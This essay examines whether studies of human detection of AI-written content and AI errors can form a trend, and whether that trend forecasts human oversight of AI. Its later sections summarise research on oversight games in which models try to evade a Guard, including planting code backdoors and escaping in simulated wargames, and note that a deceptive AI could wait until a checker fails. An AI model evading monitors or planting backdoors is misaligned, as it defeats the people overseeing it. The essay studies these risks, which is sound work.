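In the bug benchmark, people had caught 39% of the bugs that Opus 4.6 missed and 36% of those that Opus 5 missed. The share of bugs missed by both people and the AI therefore fell from 32% to 18%, almost entirely because the AI improved. An AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code would catch a smaller share of the bugs.

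The human reviewers in that benchmark hadn't seen the AI's findings. If reading Opus 5's review lowered h from 36% to 20%, roughly the drop that Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet's help, the human and Opus 5 would both miss 22% of bugs. That is worse than the 18% with independent review, but better than the 32% with Opus 4.6 and independent review.

People may also put less effort into their part of the review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate. This drop makes it risky to assume that h will stay the same as AI reviewers improve, although fewer comments don't necessarily mean fewer errors caught.

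## Whether separate studies can be joined into one trend

In most of the studies that compared models, people did worse with the newer or larger one. No single series covers more than about four years, so a longer trend would have to combine results from separate studies. The table shows the main candidates. The first six tested whether people could tell AI output from human work, and the last two tested whether they could catch AI errors.

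| Study | What reviewers judged | Models | Reviewers | Format | Result, older to newer | Same task and pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | News articles | Eight sizes of GPT-3 | US crowd workers | One at a time | Accuracy 76% to 52% | Both |
| Clark and colleagues | Stories, news, recipes | GPT-2 XL, GPT-3 | US crowd workers | One at a time | Accuracy 58% to 50% | Both |
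| Zhao and colleagues | Short answers about a character's motives | GPT-4, GPT-5 | Prolific participants | Pairs | About 75% to 65% right | Same stories and recruiting site, new human answers |
| Jones and Bergen | Live chats | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 | Volunteers, students, Prolific participants | One partner, later two | With a persona, AI passed in 20% to 77% of games, in no steady order | Neither, across rounds |
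| Epoch AI | Images | Early Midjourney, models since 2025 | US adults | AI-generated or not | Detection rate 71% to 54% | Probably both |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | Five people chosen for skill | One at a time | Average detection rate 93% to 79% | Both |
| Zhou and colleagues | Answers to five kinds of question | 32 models from 2020–23 | Prolific participants | Correct, incorrect or avoidant | 10–40% of answers misjudged, no rates by model | No comparison by model |
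| Talkington and Molzahn | Engineering solutions | GPT-4, o1 | Two university classes | Find and correct the errors | 75% of students found all or nearly all errors, then 37% found all | Neither |

### What a combined chart would show

Suppose someone plots the origin-detection percentages by the year each model came out, leaving out the live chats at first.

| Release year | Percentage |
|---|---|
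| 2019 | 58% (GPT-2 XL) |
| 2020 | 50% and 52% (GPT-3, two studies) |
| 2022 | 71% (early Midjourney) |
| 2023 | 75% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 93% (GPT-4o), 79% (o1-pro) |
| 2025 | 65% (GPT-5), 54% (image models since 2025) |

In every study that contributes two of these nine figures, people did worse against the newer model. A straight line through all nine still rises by about 3 points a year, because the early figures come from untrained crowd workers and the 2024 figures from five people chosen for their skill. Adding GPT-4.5 (27%) and GPT-5 (41%) from the side-by-side Turing tests makes the line almost exactly flat, but the chart then has two figures for GPT-5 that differ by 24 points.

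The chart also mixes accuracies on single items, accuracies on pairs and detection rates.

Comparing the changes within each study is safer. On the single-item scale, d′ fell by about 0.4 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in Clark and colleagues' study, by about 0.4 from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when people looked for the AI's answer, and by about 0.45 for images if the false alarm rate stayed the same. These falls are similar in size, but the first occurred between models released less than a year apart, while the last spans about three years. The d′ of Clark and colleagues' reviewers also could not fall further because it had reached zero. The studies therefore show the same direction of change but don't establish a common rate.

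### Thirty studies and no trend by year

Literature reviews face the same difficulty. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Mark Ramos reviewed 30 studies of human detection published in 2025 and 2026. Their designs, participants and measures varied so much that he didn't calculate a combined result. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, concluded that people couldn't reliably beat chance. Six, with 916 participants, concluded that they could, and the other seven didn't state a conclusion either way.

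Ramos concludes that people generally don't do reliably better than chance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only eight of the review's 34 accuracy estimates had confidence intervals entirely above 50%, but Ramos based the intervals on the number of reviewers, not the number of items each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but this doesn't count as clearly above chance because there were only two reviewers.

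The review can't show a trend by year either. Its summary of the studies doesn't consistently record which AI model made the content, and publication year is a poor substitute. For example, one of the 2026 papers tested surgeons on manuscripts written by ChatGPT-4, a model from 2023.

A change in the mix of studies could also look like a trend. The intervals lay above 50% for all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text, so detection would seem better in a year with more voice studies. In one small study of conversations, accuracy was 85% among people who knew their partner might be an AI and 52% among those who didn't. In a study of images, people recognised 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

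### Three changes at once

Even a laboratory that repeated the same test every year would have trouble explaining a change in detection rates. If it always tested the latest model on the current public, each round would have a newer model and reviewers who had had another year to get used to AI. A fall of 4 points a year could mean that models became 4 points harder to detect while reviewers stayed the same, or that models became 10 points harder to detect while reviewers improved by 6. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

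An invented example shows what is missing. Reviewers see pairs of texts and pick the AI's.

| | Reviewers in 2023 | Reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a 2023 model | 75% right | Not tested |
| Text by a 2026 model | Impossible to test | 60% right |

The laboratory can fill the top right cell by showing the old texts to new reviewers, and researchers could do the same with the 2024 images. Suppose the new reviewers get 80% right. The bottom left cell will always be empty, because nobody in 2023 could have read text by a 2026 model. Any claim about how the 2023 reviewers would have done on the 2026 text depends on an assumption about what people learned in between.

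Automatic detectors have a similar problem, since their training is a kind of experience. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors to find AI-written passages in English and Russian texts written partly by people. They scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI passages found with the share of flags that were right. One detector's F1 rose by 0.109 for each year later that a model came out, while the other's rose by 0.045, which wasn't statistically significant.

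Tolstykh and colleagues advise against concluding from this that newer models are easier to catch. The oldest models in their test, including the first LLaMA and the Russian model ruGPT, were small open models that rarely appeared in the training data. Models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini family supplied at least 90% of the test texts and closely resembled the training data. A cleaner test would compare models of the same size and openness from different years.

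A detector can sometimes identify text from a model family that was left out of its training data. When Tolstykh and colleagues retrained a classifier without any models from one family, its F1 on that family fell by less than 1.5%. But they tried this with only three families and tested recent models from each, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would work on the oldest models. Many human readers also learned what AI writing looks like from a few popular chatbots, so their scores may partly reflect how closely a new model's writing resembles the writing of those chatbots.

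### The 1986 reading scores

Educational testers met a related problem decades ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students to track what they know over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that the 1986 reading results showed a steep fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. This was apparently the first abnormal result in the programme's 18 years, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

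*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an outside panel blamed changes in the test. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and answered more questions about their background. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because stricter graduation rules might have pushed weaker students to drop out.

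One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the fall was real and pointing to a shift away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. Because the test and the teaching had both changed, no one could settle the argument from the scores alone.

NAEP tested students again in 1988, and Albert Beaton, Rebecca Zwick and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading ability had declined slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988, for reasons they didn't fully understand. The steep fall in the original results probably arose because students had met the 1984 questions in a different context. The investigators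 advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick (1992) attributes the steep fall partly to a change in the order of the material.

NAEP then split into a main test, which may change with teaching, and a separate long-term test, which keeps the same questions, booklets and procedures (Kolen, *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*). Neither test can both keep up with teaching and stay the same, because a test that never changes becomes outdated. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) calls this a fundamental tension.

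The changes to NAEP in 1986 were small compared with the differences between detection studies. The format, chat length and source of reviewers all changed within the Turing test series alone.

### A design that could support a trend

Researchers could start with a fixed set of outputs from several older models and human work of the same kind. In each round, a new random sample of reviewers would judge this set mixed with outputs from new models, under the same instructions and time limits as before. They would prompt every model and select its outputs by the same rules. The researchers would record false alarms as well as detections, and ask reviewers how often they use AI and whether they edit its writing.

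A second group of reviewers would return for every round. If fresh samples of reviewers get better at judging the anchors but the returning panel doesn't, the makeup of the public has probably changed, for instance because more people now use AI every day. If both get better, individuals are probably learning. The panel can't replace the fresh samples, because its members get practice from the test itself and the keenest may be the most likely to stay. Panel members shouldn't see the right answers, and they should get different anchors each round so that they don't recognise any.

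Anchors can also change in difficulty while their content stays the same. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a NAEP science question on acid rain, which was used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science. Old ChatGPT text could likewise become easier to detect after newspapers report that it overuses "delve". ELIZA may already have become harder or easier to identify in the Turing tests.

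Using anchors from several model generations makes such drift easier to notice. If one anchor suddenly becomes much easier than the others, it probably needs replacing. Beaton, Zwick and colleagues recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A detection study could follow the same rule when using a recent model's outputs as anchors.

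When the format has to change, researchers can run the old and new formats side by side for one round, with reviewers assigned to each at random, and measure the effect of the switch. Even before the 1986 anomaly, NAEP had tested what it called bridge samples under conditions similar to those of earlier years, which suggests that the old format has to be repeated exactly.

### Putting reviewers and items on one scale

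A single reviewer can't judge thousands of items, so different people have to see different sets. The simplest version of item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, makes their results comparable. It gives each reviewer an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% for easier items and falls towards zero for harder ones. School tests often use a version that sets a minimum chance to allow for lucky guesses. A 50% minimum would be a mistake here, because reviewers picked the human over GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time.

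In tests that show one item at a time, the model must also include a term for suspicion, t, which is added to θ − b for AI-made items and subtracted for human-made ones. A suspicious reviewer then does better on AI items and worse on human ones, without being rated as more able.

The predictions depend only on the difference between reviewer ability (θ) and text difficulty (b). Accuracy of 60% could therefore come from average reviewers with average texts or from excellent reviewers with very difficult texts. If two studies share no texts and no reviewers, each has its own scale, with no way to convert between them. Texts or reviewers common to both studies, called anchors, make it possible to put the results on one scale.

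We can illustrate this with the invented example if we assume, for simplicity, that all reviewers in a given year are equally able and all texts by a given model are equally hard, and set the 2023 reviewers' ability to 0.

1. The 2023 reviewers get 75% right on the old texts, so θ − b is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the old texts have a difficulty of −1.10.
2. The 2026 reviewers get 80% right on the same texts, so θ − b is 1.39 and their ability is 0.29.
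3. They get 60% right on the new texts, so θ − b is 0.41 and the new texts have a difficulty of −0.12.
4. With an ability of 0, the 2023 reviewers would have got 1 / (1 + e^−0.12), or 53%, right on the new texts.

This fills in the cell that nobody could test. For reviewers like those of 2023, accuracy falls by 22 points, from 75% to 53%, rather than the 15 points in the raw figures.

The answer depends on assuming that what people had learned by 2026 helps as much with new texts as with old ones. If they had learned only the old model's writing patterns, the 2023 reviewers would also have got 60% right on the new texts, and the true fall would be 15 points. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but not GPT-4's, so experience doesn't always help equally with different models.

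*Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessments* (2009) warns that a poor choice of which questions go to which students can bias estimates of both difficulty and ability. In large school assessments, students tend to do worse on questions near the end, so anchors should appear equally often in every position. NAEP was already using item response theory in 1986, but that didn't prevent the anomaly. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that the method assumes a question's position and surroundings make no difference, and that violating this assumption can cause unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes.

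Statistical models can sometimes reconcile tests that share no questions. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) develops one for state tests and NAEP, which can show different trends for the same students. The model compares the two tests' trends in the same states. Detection studies rarely overlap this way, because few test the same models on the same population at the same time.

### Anchors for error detection

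Anchors for error detection are harder to make, because someone has to establish which solutions are wrong and why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked most of them as correct or flawed and described the errors. The science set has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level questions.

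The descriptions let researchers check whether a reviewer found the actual error or just rejected the answer. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified the specific problem in 34% of flawed answers, and the best AI model did so in 80%. Human scores on these items therefore have plenty of room to rise or fall, which is necessary for an anchor.

The set is less suitable as a sample of the errors any model makes. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 would get about 80% of them wrong. They had GPT-4 plant errors in many of the other solutions, and experts then made some of these harder to notice. The same items could be used in every round to compare reviewers over time, but the detection rate on them wouldn't be the rate for GPT-4's ordinary mistakes. Planted errors may also differ from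 the errors newer models make, so reviewers could do equally well on these items each round while missing more of the newer models' errors.

The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. Partway through, they told the clinicians that the AI did badly on these questions. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%, while the others stayed at 54%. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not have caused the change. A trend study would still need to keep such information constant.

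The solutions are also public, so developers may include them in training data and reviewers could find them online. A long-running study would need to keep at least some of its anchors secret.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

Release date is the easiest measure of progress to find, and it suits the question of when people might lose the ability to detect errors, but models released in the same month can differ greatly. Parameter counts worked for GPT-3 because Brown and colleagues compared versions of one model. They work badly across model families, and companies often keep them secret. Training compute has the same drawbacks, and it doesn't show whether a developer used it to improve reasoning, coding or writing style.

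A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models from different companies on one scale, but a model can get better at mathematics without writing more like a person. Tolstykh and colleagues instead used public ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Their detectors were slightly better at catching text from highly rated models, but these models were also the best represented in the training data.

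In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied how well AI models make forecasts, not how well people detect AI. They note that a model's score on the Epoch index tends to rise along with its release date and with changes in training and design. To separate the effects of size and instruction training, they compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without further training to follow instructions. Both affected the forecasts. A detection study could use the same comparison to find out whether people miss more errors because a model is larger or because developers trained it to please human raters.

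The choice of measure can matter just as much. On long-range forecasts in a simulated world, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better when scored on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) and worse when scored on the full range of outcomes they predicted (−0.42). In detection studies, the detection rate and d′ could likewise move in opposite directions as models improve.

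Plotting the results against any single horizontal axis, such as release date or capability score, would not account for differences in prompts. GPT-4.5's pass rate halved when it was not prompted to adopt a persona.

### How many judgements a trend needs

Small differences near chance take a great deal of data to confirm. If every judgement is independent, the number needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

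where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgements needed per model |
|---|---|
| 71% and 54% | about 120 |
| 75% and 65% | about 330 |
| 54% and 50% | about 2,400 |
| 54% and 52% | about 9,800 |

A modest study can show that detection accuracy has fallen a long way, but showing whether it has stopped falling takes a very large one. Brown and colleagues had fewer than 1,800 judgements of articles in the full GPT-3 group. That is too few to distinguish 54% from 52%, or to tell whether accuracy is levelling off at chance or has just begun to fall below it.

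Real judgements aren't independent, because some reviewers are better than others. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between any two of them is r, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 9,800 judgements become about 19,000, from about 950 people per model. Having the same people judge both models' outputs reduces the required number, because differences between reviewers then partly cancel out.

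Detection rates also vary from item to item. In the large 2024 experiment with AI images, rates for individual images typically differed from the average by about 15 points. With that much variation, distinguishing a 54% detection rate from a 52% one would take almost 900 different items per model, even with unlimited reviewers.

Measuring error detection could take too much time to be practical. The clinicians who worked on *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that pace, 9,800 judgements would take more than 4,700 hours for each model.

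## Whether the trend forecasts human oversight

Someone who sees detection fall from one model to the next may conclude that people will soon be unable to oversee AI. That forecast rests on four premises:

1. People have become worse at detection as models improved.
2. Models will keep becoming more capable.
3. Detection will keep falling as they do.
4. The detection that laboratories measure is the ability that oversight needs.

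Untrained people have become worse at telling AI work from human work. Their performance fell as GPT-3 models got larger, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and from early Midjourney images to recent ones. There is much less evidence on how well people catch AI errors, and a composition effect could explain some of the apparent decline. A forecast of human oversight based on this trend therefore relies mostly on measurements of how well people recognize AI work, which is less relevant to oversight than how well they catch errors.

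### Will models keep getting more capable?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 170 software and research tasks. The best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

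Extending the 2025 line would have given about six hours by then. Kwa and colleagues also estimated from their line that models would manage tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer pace, starting from 27 hours, models would get there around September 2027. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the old line now looks much too slow.

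Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

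It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast has failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Soon after the prediction, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the prediction was much too low. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the prediction. The interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to show whether the prediction was too low.

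The intervals are so wide partly because few long tasks have reliable human times. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

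AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner as a result, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

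Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap could come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Capability will very probably keep rising over the next few models, though the pace is hard to predict.

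### Will detection keep falling with them?

A curve fitted to the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 would have predicted people's accuracy at detecting the full model's text to within about 3 percentage points. That is encouraging, but it is the only such test, and it was an easy one. METR's record shows that a trend in capability can last for years, but not how detection depends on capability.

Even if we knew how detection depends on the time horizon, a wrong estimate of the pace of progress would still make the forecast wrong. If detection fell by 5 points every time the time horizon doubled, a 20-point fall would take 28 months at the 2025 pace but about 14 months at the pace METR reported in November 2026, leaving half as long to prepare.

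Equal steps on a time-horizon chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If detection depends on the difficulty a model can handle, detection rates might hardly change over one doubling of the horizon and drop sharply over the next.

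Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so how well a line fits past results is weak evidence of how well it will predict future ones. Extending the line by one model generation is much safer than extending it by five.

### A perfect imitation and a wrong answer

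The premise that laboratory detection measures what oversight needs is the weakest of the four, because most of the trend data concern origin.

If a model imitated human writing perfectly, readers could not tell its text from a person's, even with more time or training. They would need outside evidence, such as a record of who typed it. Chance is therefore a natural end point for accuracy in origin detection, though a well-chosen persona can push accuracy below chance for a while.

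Error detection depends on how much work the reviewer does, and a single detection rate for each model leaves this out. A reviewer who does no better than chance after two minutes may find the error after two hours, or by running a test. Better writing doesn't remove errors, so anyone who redoes a wrong sum can still find the mistake.

Suppose reviewers need 10 minutes to catch 80% of one model's errors and 40 minutes to catch 80% of its successor's. A laboratory that always allows five minutes would record a steep fall in detection, but an organisation that gives reviewers 40 minutes would still catch 80% of the errors. The time reviewers need to reach a given detection rate would therefore be more informative about oversight than their detection rate within a fixed time.

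Mathematics offers the clearest way to expose errors without relying on a reader to notice them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long argument but obvious once someone points it out. The withdrawals don't give a detection rate because they don't show how many errors remained.

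The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. The computer verifies every step, so readers no longer need to be able to spot a bad one. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about, which is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof.

Much of the work that needs oversight has no such test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that training has improved models most in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. Models also did worse on METR's tests of judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful,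 and people were better than models at scoring philosophical arguments.

Uneven progress across tasks complicates the forecast. Models have improved fastest on tasks where tests can replace some human judgement. They are weaker on tasks that depend on human judgement, and METR's staff could still recognise bad work there. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. If models produce plans that look sound to experts but fail years later, extra hours of review may not expose the mistakes in time.

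### Checking that nobody pays for

The ability to find errors only helps if someone checks the work. About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts came without proof code. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, checking them all would take one person about eight years, and most of the people qualified to do it have their own research.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of this problem in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They argue that early commercial AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code partly because people can check these in seconds. For longer and riskier tasks, companies may profit from using work that nobody has properly verified, since others bear some of the harm.

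Better models can make checking seem less worthwhile even if reviewers still catch the same share of errors. Suppose a check costs £50 and catches 60% of errors, each of which would cost the organisation £1,000. If one output in ten contains an error, a check prevents £60 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. If one in fifty does, a check prevents only £12 of damage on average, and a manager who looks only at these costs would stop checking. A laboratory experiment would not show this change because its participants are paid to check everything.

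But verification costs aren't fixed. Once proof code exists, a computer can check it cheaply, and an organisation can require a model to supply tests or sources with its answer. Reviewers can also concentrate on work where an error would do the most harm. If a mistake in one output in fifty would cost £10,000, the manager in the example should still pay to check that output, because the check would prevent £120 of damage on average.

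### Overseers and models as opponents

Some researchers have tried to model oversight directly instead of extending a line of detection rates. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to evade oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The scores use the Elo system from chess, which converts a difference in score into a chance of winning:

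chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the Guard's score and H is the Houdini's. With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues then related these scores to general capability, g, which they measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena. Their fitted curve has three straight pieces:

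- score = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- score = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- score = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak for extra capability to raise its score. Between g₁ and g₂, its score rises by α points for each point of capability. Above g₂, its score stops rising because it already plays as well as the game allows. Results from a simple counting game showed all three ranges. For games that didn't show all three, the researchers used a simpler line.

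| Game | The Guard's task | Houdini's score as capability rises | Guard's score as capability rises | Estimated success, 400-point capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
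| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

All the Guards were AI models, but the formula can also be applied to a human reviewer whose skill never changed. G would stay fixed, so the result would depend on how H changed. As models got stronger, the reviewer would do about as well as before in Debate and Wargames, but their chance of winning in Mafia and Backdoor Code would fall towards zero. A single trend for "oversight" would hide this difference.

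To win at Backdoor Code, a Houdini had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, failed on an input the Houdini chose, and escaped the Guard's suspicion. More capable models won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models, so their higher win rate does not reflect a decline in detection.

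Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, Guard and Houdini scores both rise by one point per point of capability, and the final model's Houdini score equals the first Guard's score. Oversight in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two equal steps, each Guard's score is 200 points above the Houdini score of the model it oversees, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. A third step lowers the chain's success rate to 56%.

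Chains don't help in every game. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal capability are evenly matched, oversight across the same 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time with one step and only 6% with two. The success rates in the table are for the best number of steps. Even the 51.7% for Debate is barely better than a judge's guessing.

These percentages don't forecast human oversight. The models are now obsolete, and the researchers prompted them to be deceptive rather than training them to be. Many backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation for chains also assumes that the fitted lines continue and that each step is independent, but in practice an early mistake could spoil every later step. Adding human Guards to the same games would show where people stand on the scale and how quickly their chances of winning change.

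### Human skill that runs down

A reviewer's skill doesn't stay fixed in practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat it as a stock that shrinks without practice and grows with training. They measure it through sensitivity (d′). If sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = untrained ability + specialist skill + automated checker

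In one of their examples, the three parts are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25, which gives a d′ of 2.99. Reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work would then catch 91% of errors. If the checker fails, d′ drops to 1.65 and the reviewers catch 50% of errors.

Gan and Gan simulate organisations that balance the cost of keeping people skilled against the harm from missed errors. The organisations differ only in the quality of the checker.

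| Quality of automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With a better checker, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation spends less on it. This can be sensible, since the organisation's expected costs fall. But a study that measured detection only while the checker worked would show a rise from 87% to 99% and miss the loss of unaided ability. Trend studies need to test reviewers both with and without their usual tools.

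Retraining after a failure may come too late. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout would have to start at about 1.37 (1/0.9³). Accepting more false alarms helps immediately. In the simulation with the best checker, letting reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

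The simulated numbers don't measure how fast real reviewers lose skill. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so lost skill isn't the only explanation. The simulated errors also don't adapt to the reviewers, whereas a deceptive AI could wait until the checker failed.

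The decline isn't inevitable either. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year. Organisations could set similar rules for people who review AI. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, without such rules, users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention, and developers may then train models on the resulting poor feedback.

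### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They started from a measure of how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

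Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

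Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a similarity of 0.5, 12% do. Replacing the second AI with a person who catches only half the errors would cut this to 10%, provided the person's misses are independent of the first AI's. People can therefore remain useful reviewers after their detection rate falls well below an AI's, as long as they notice different errors.

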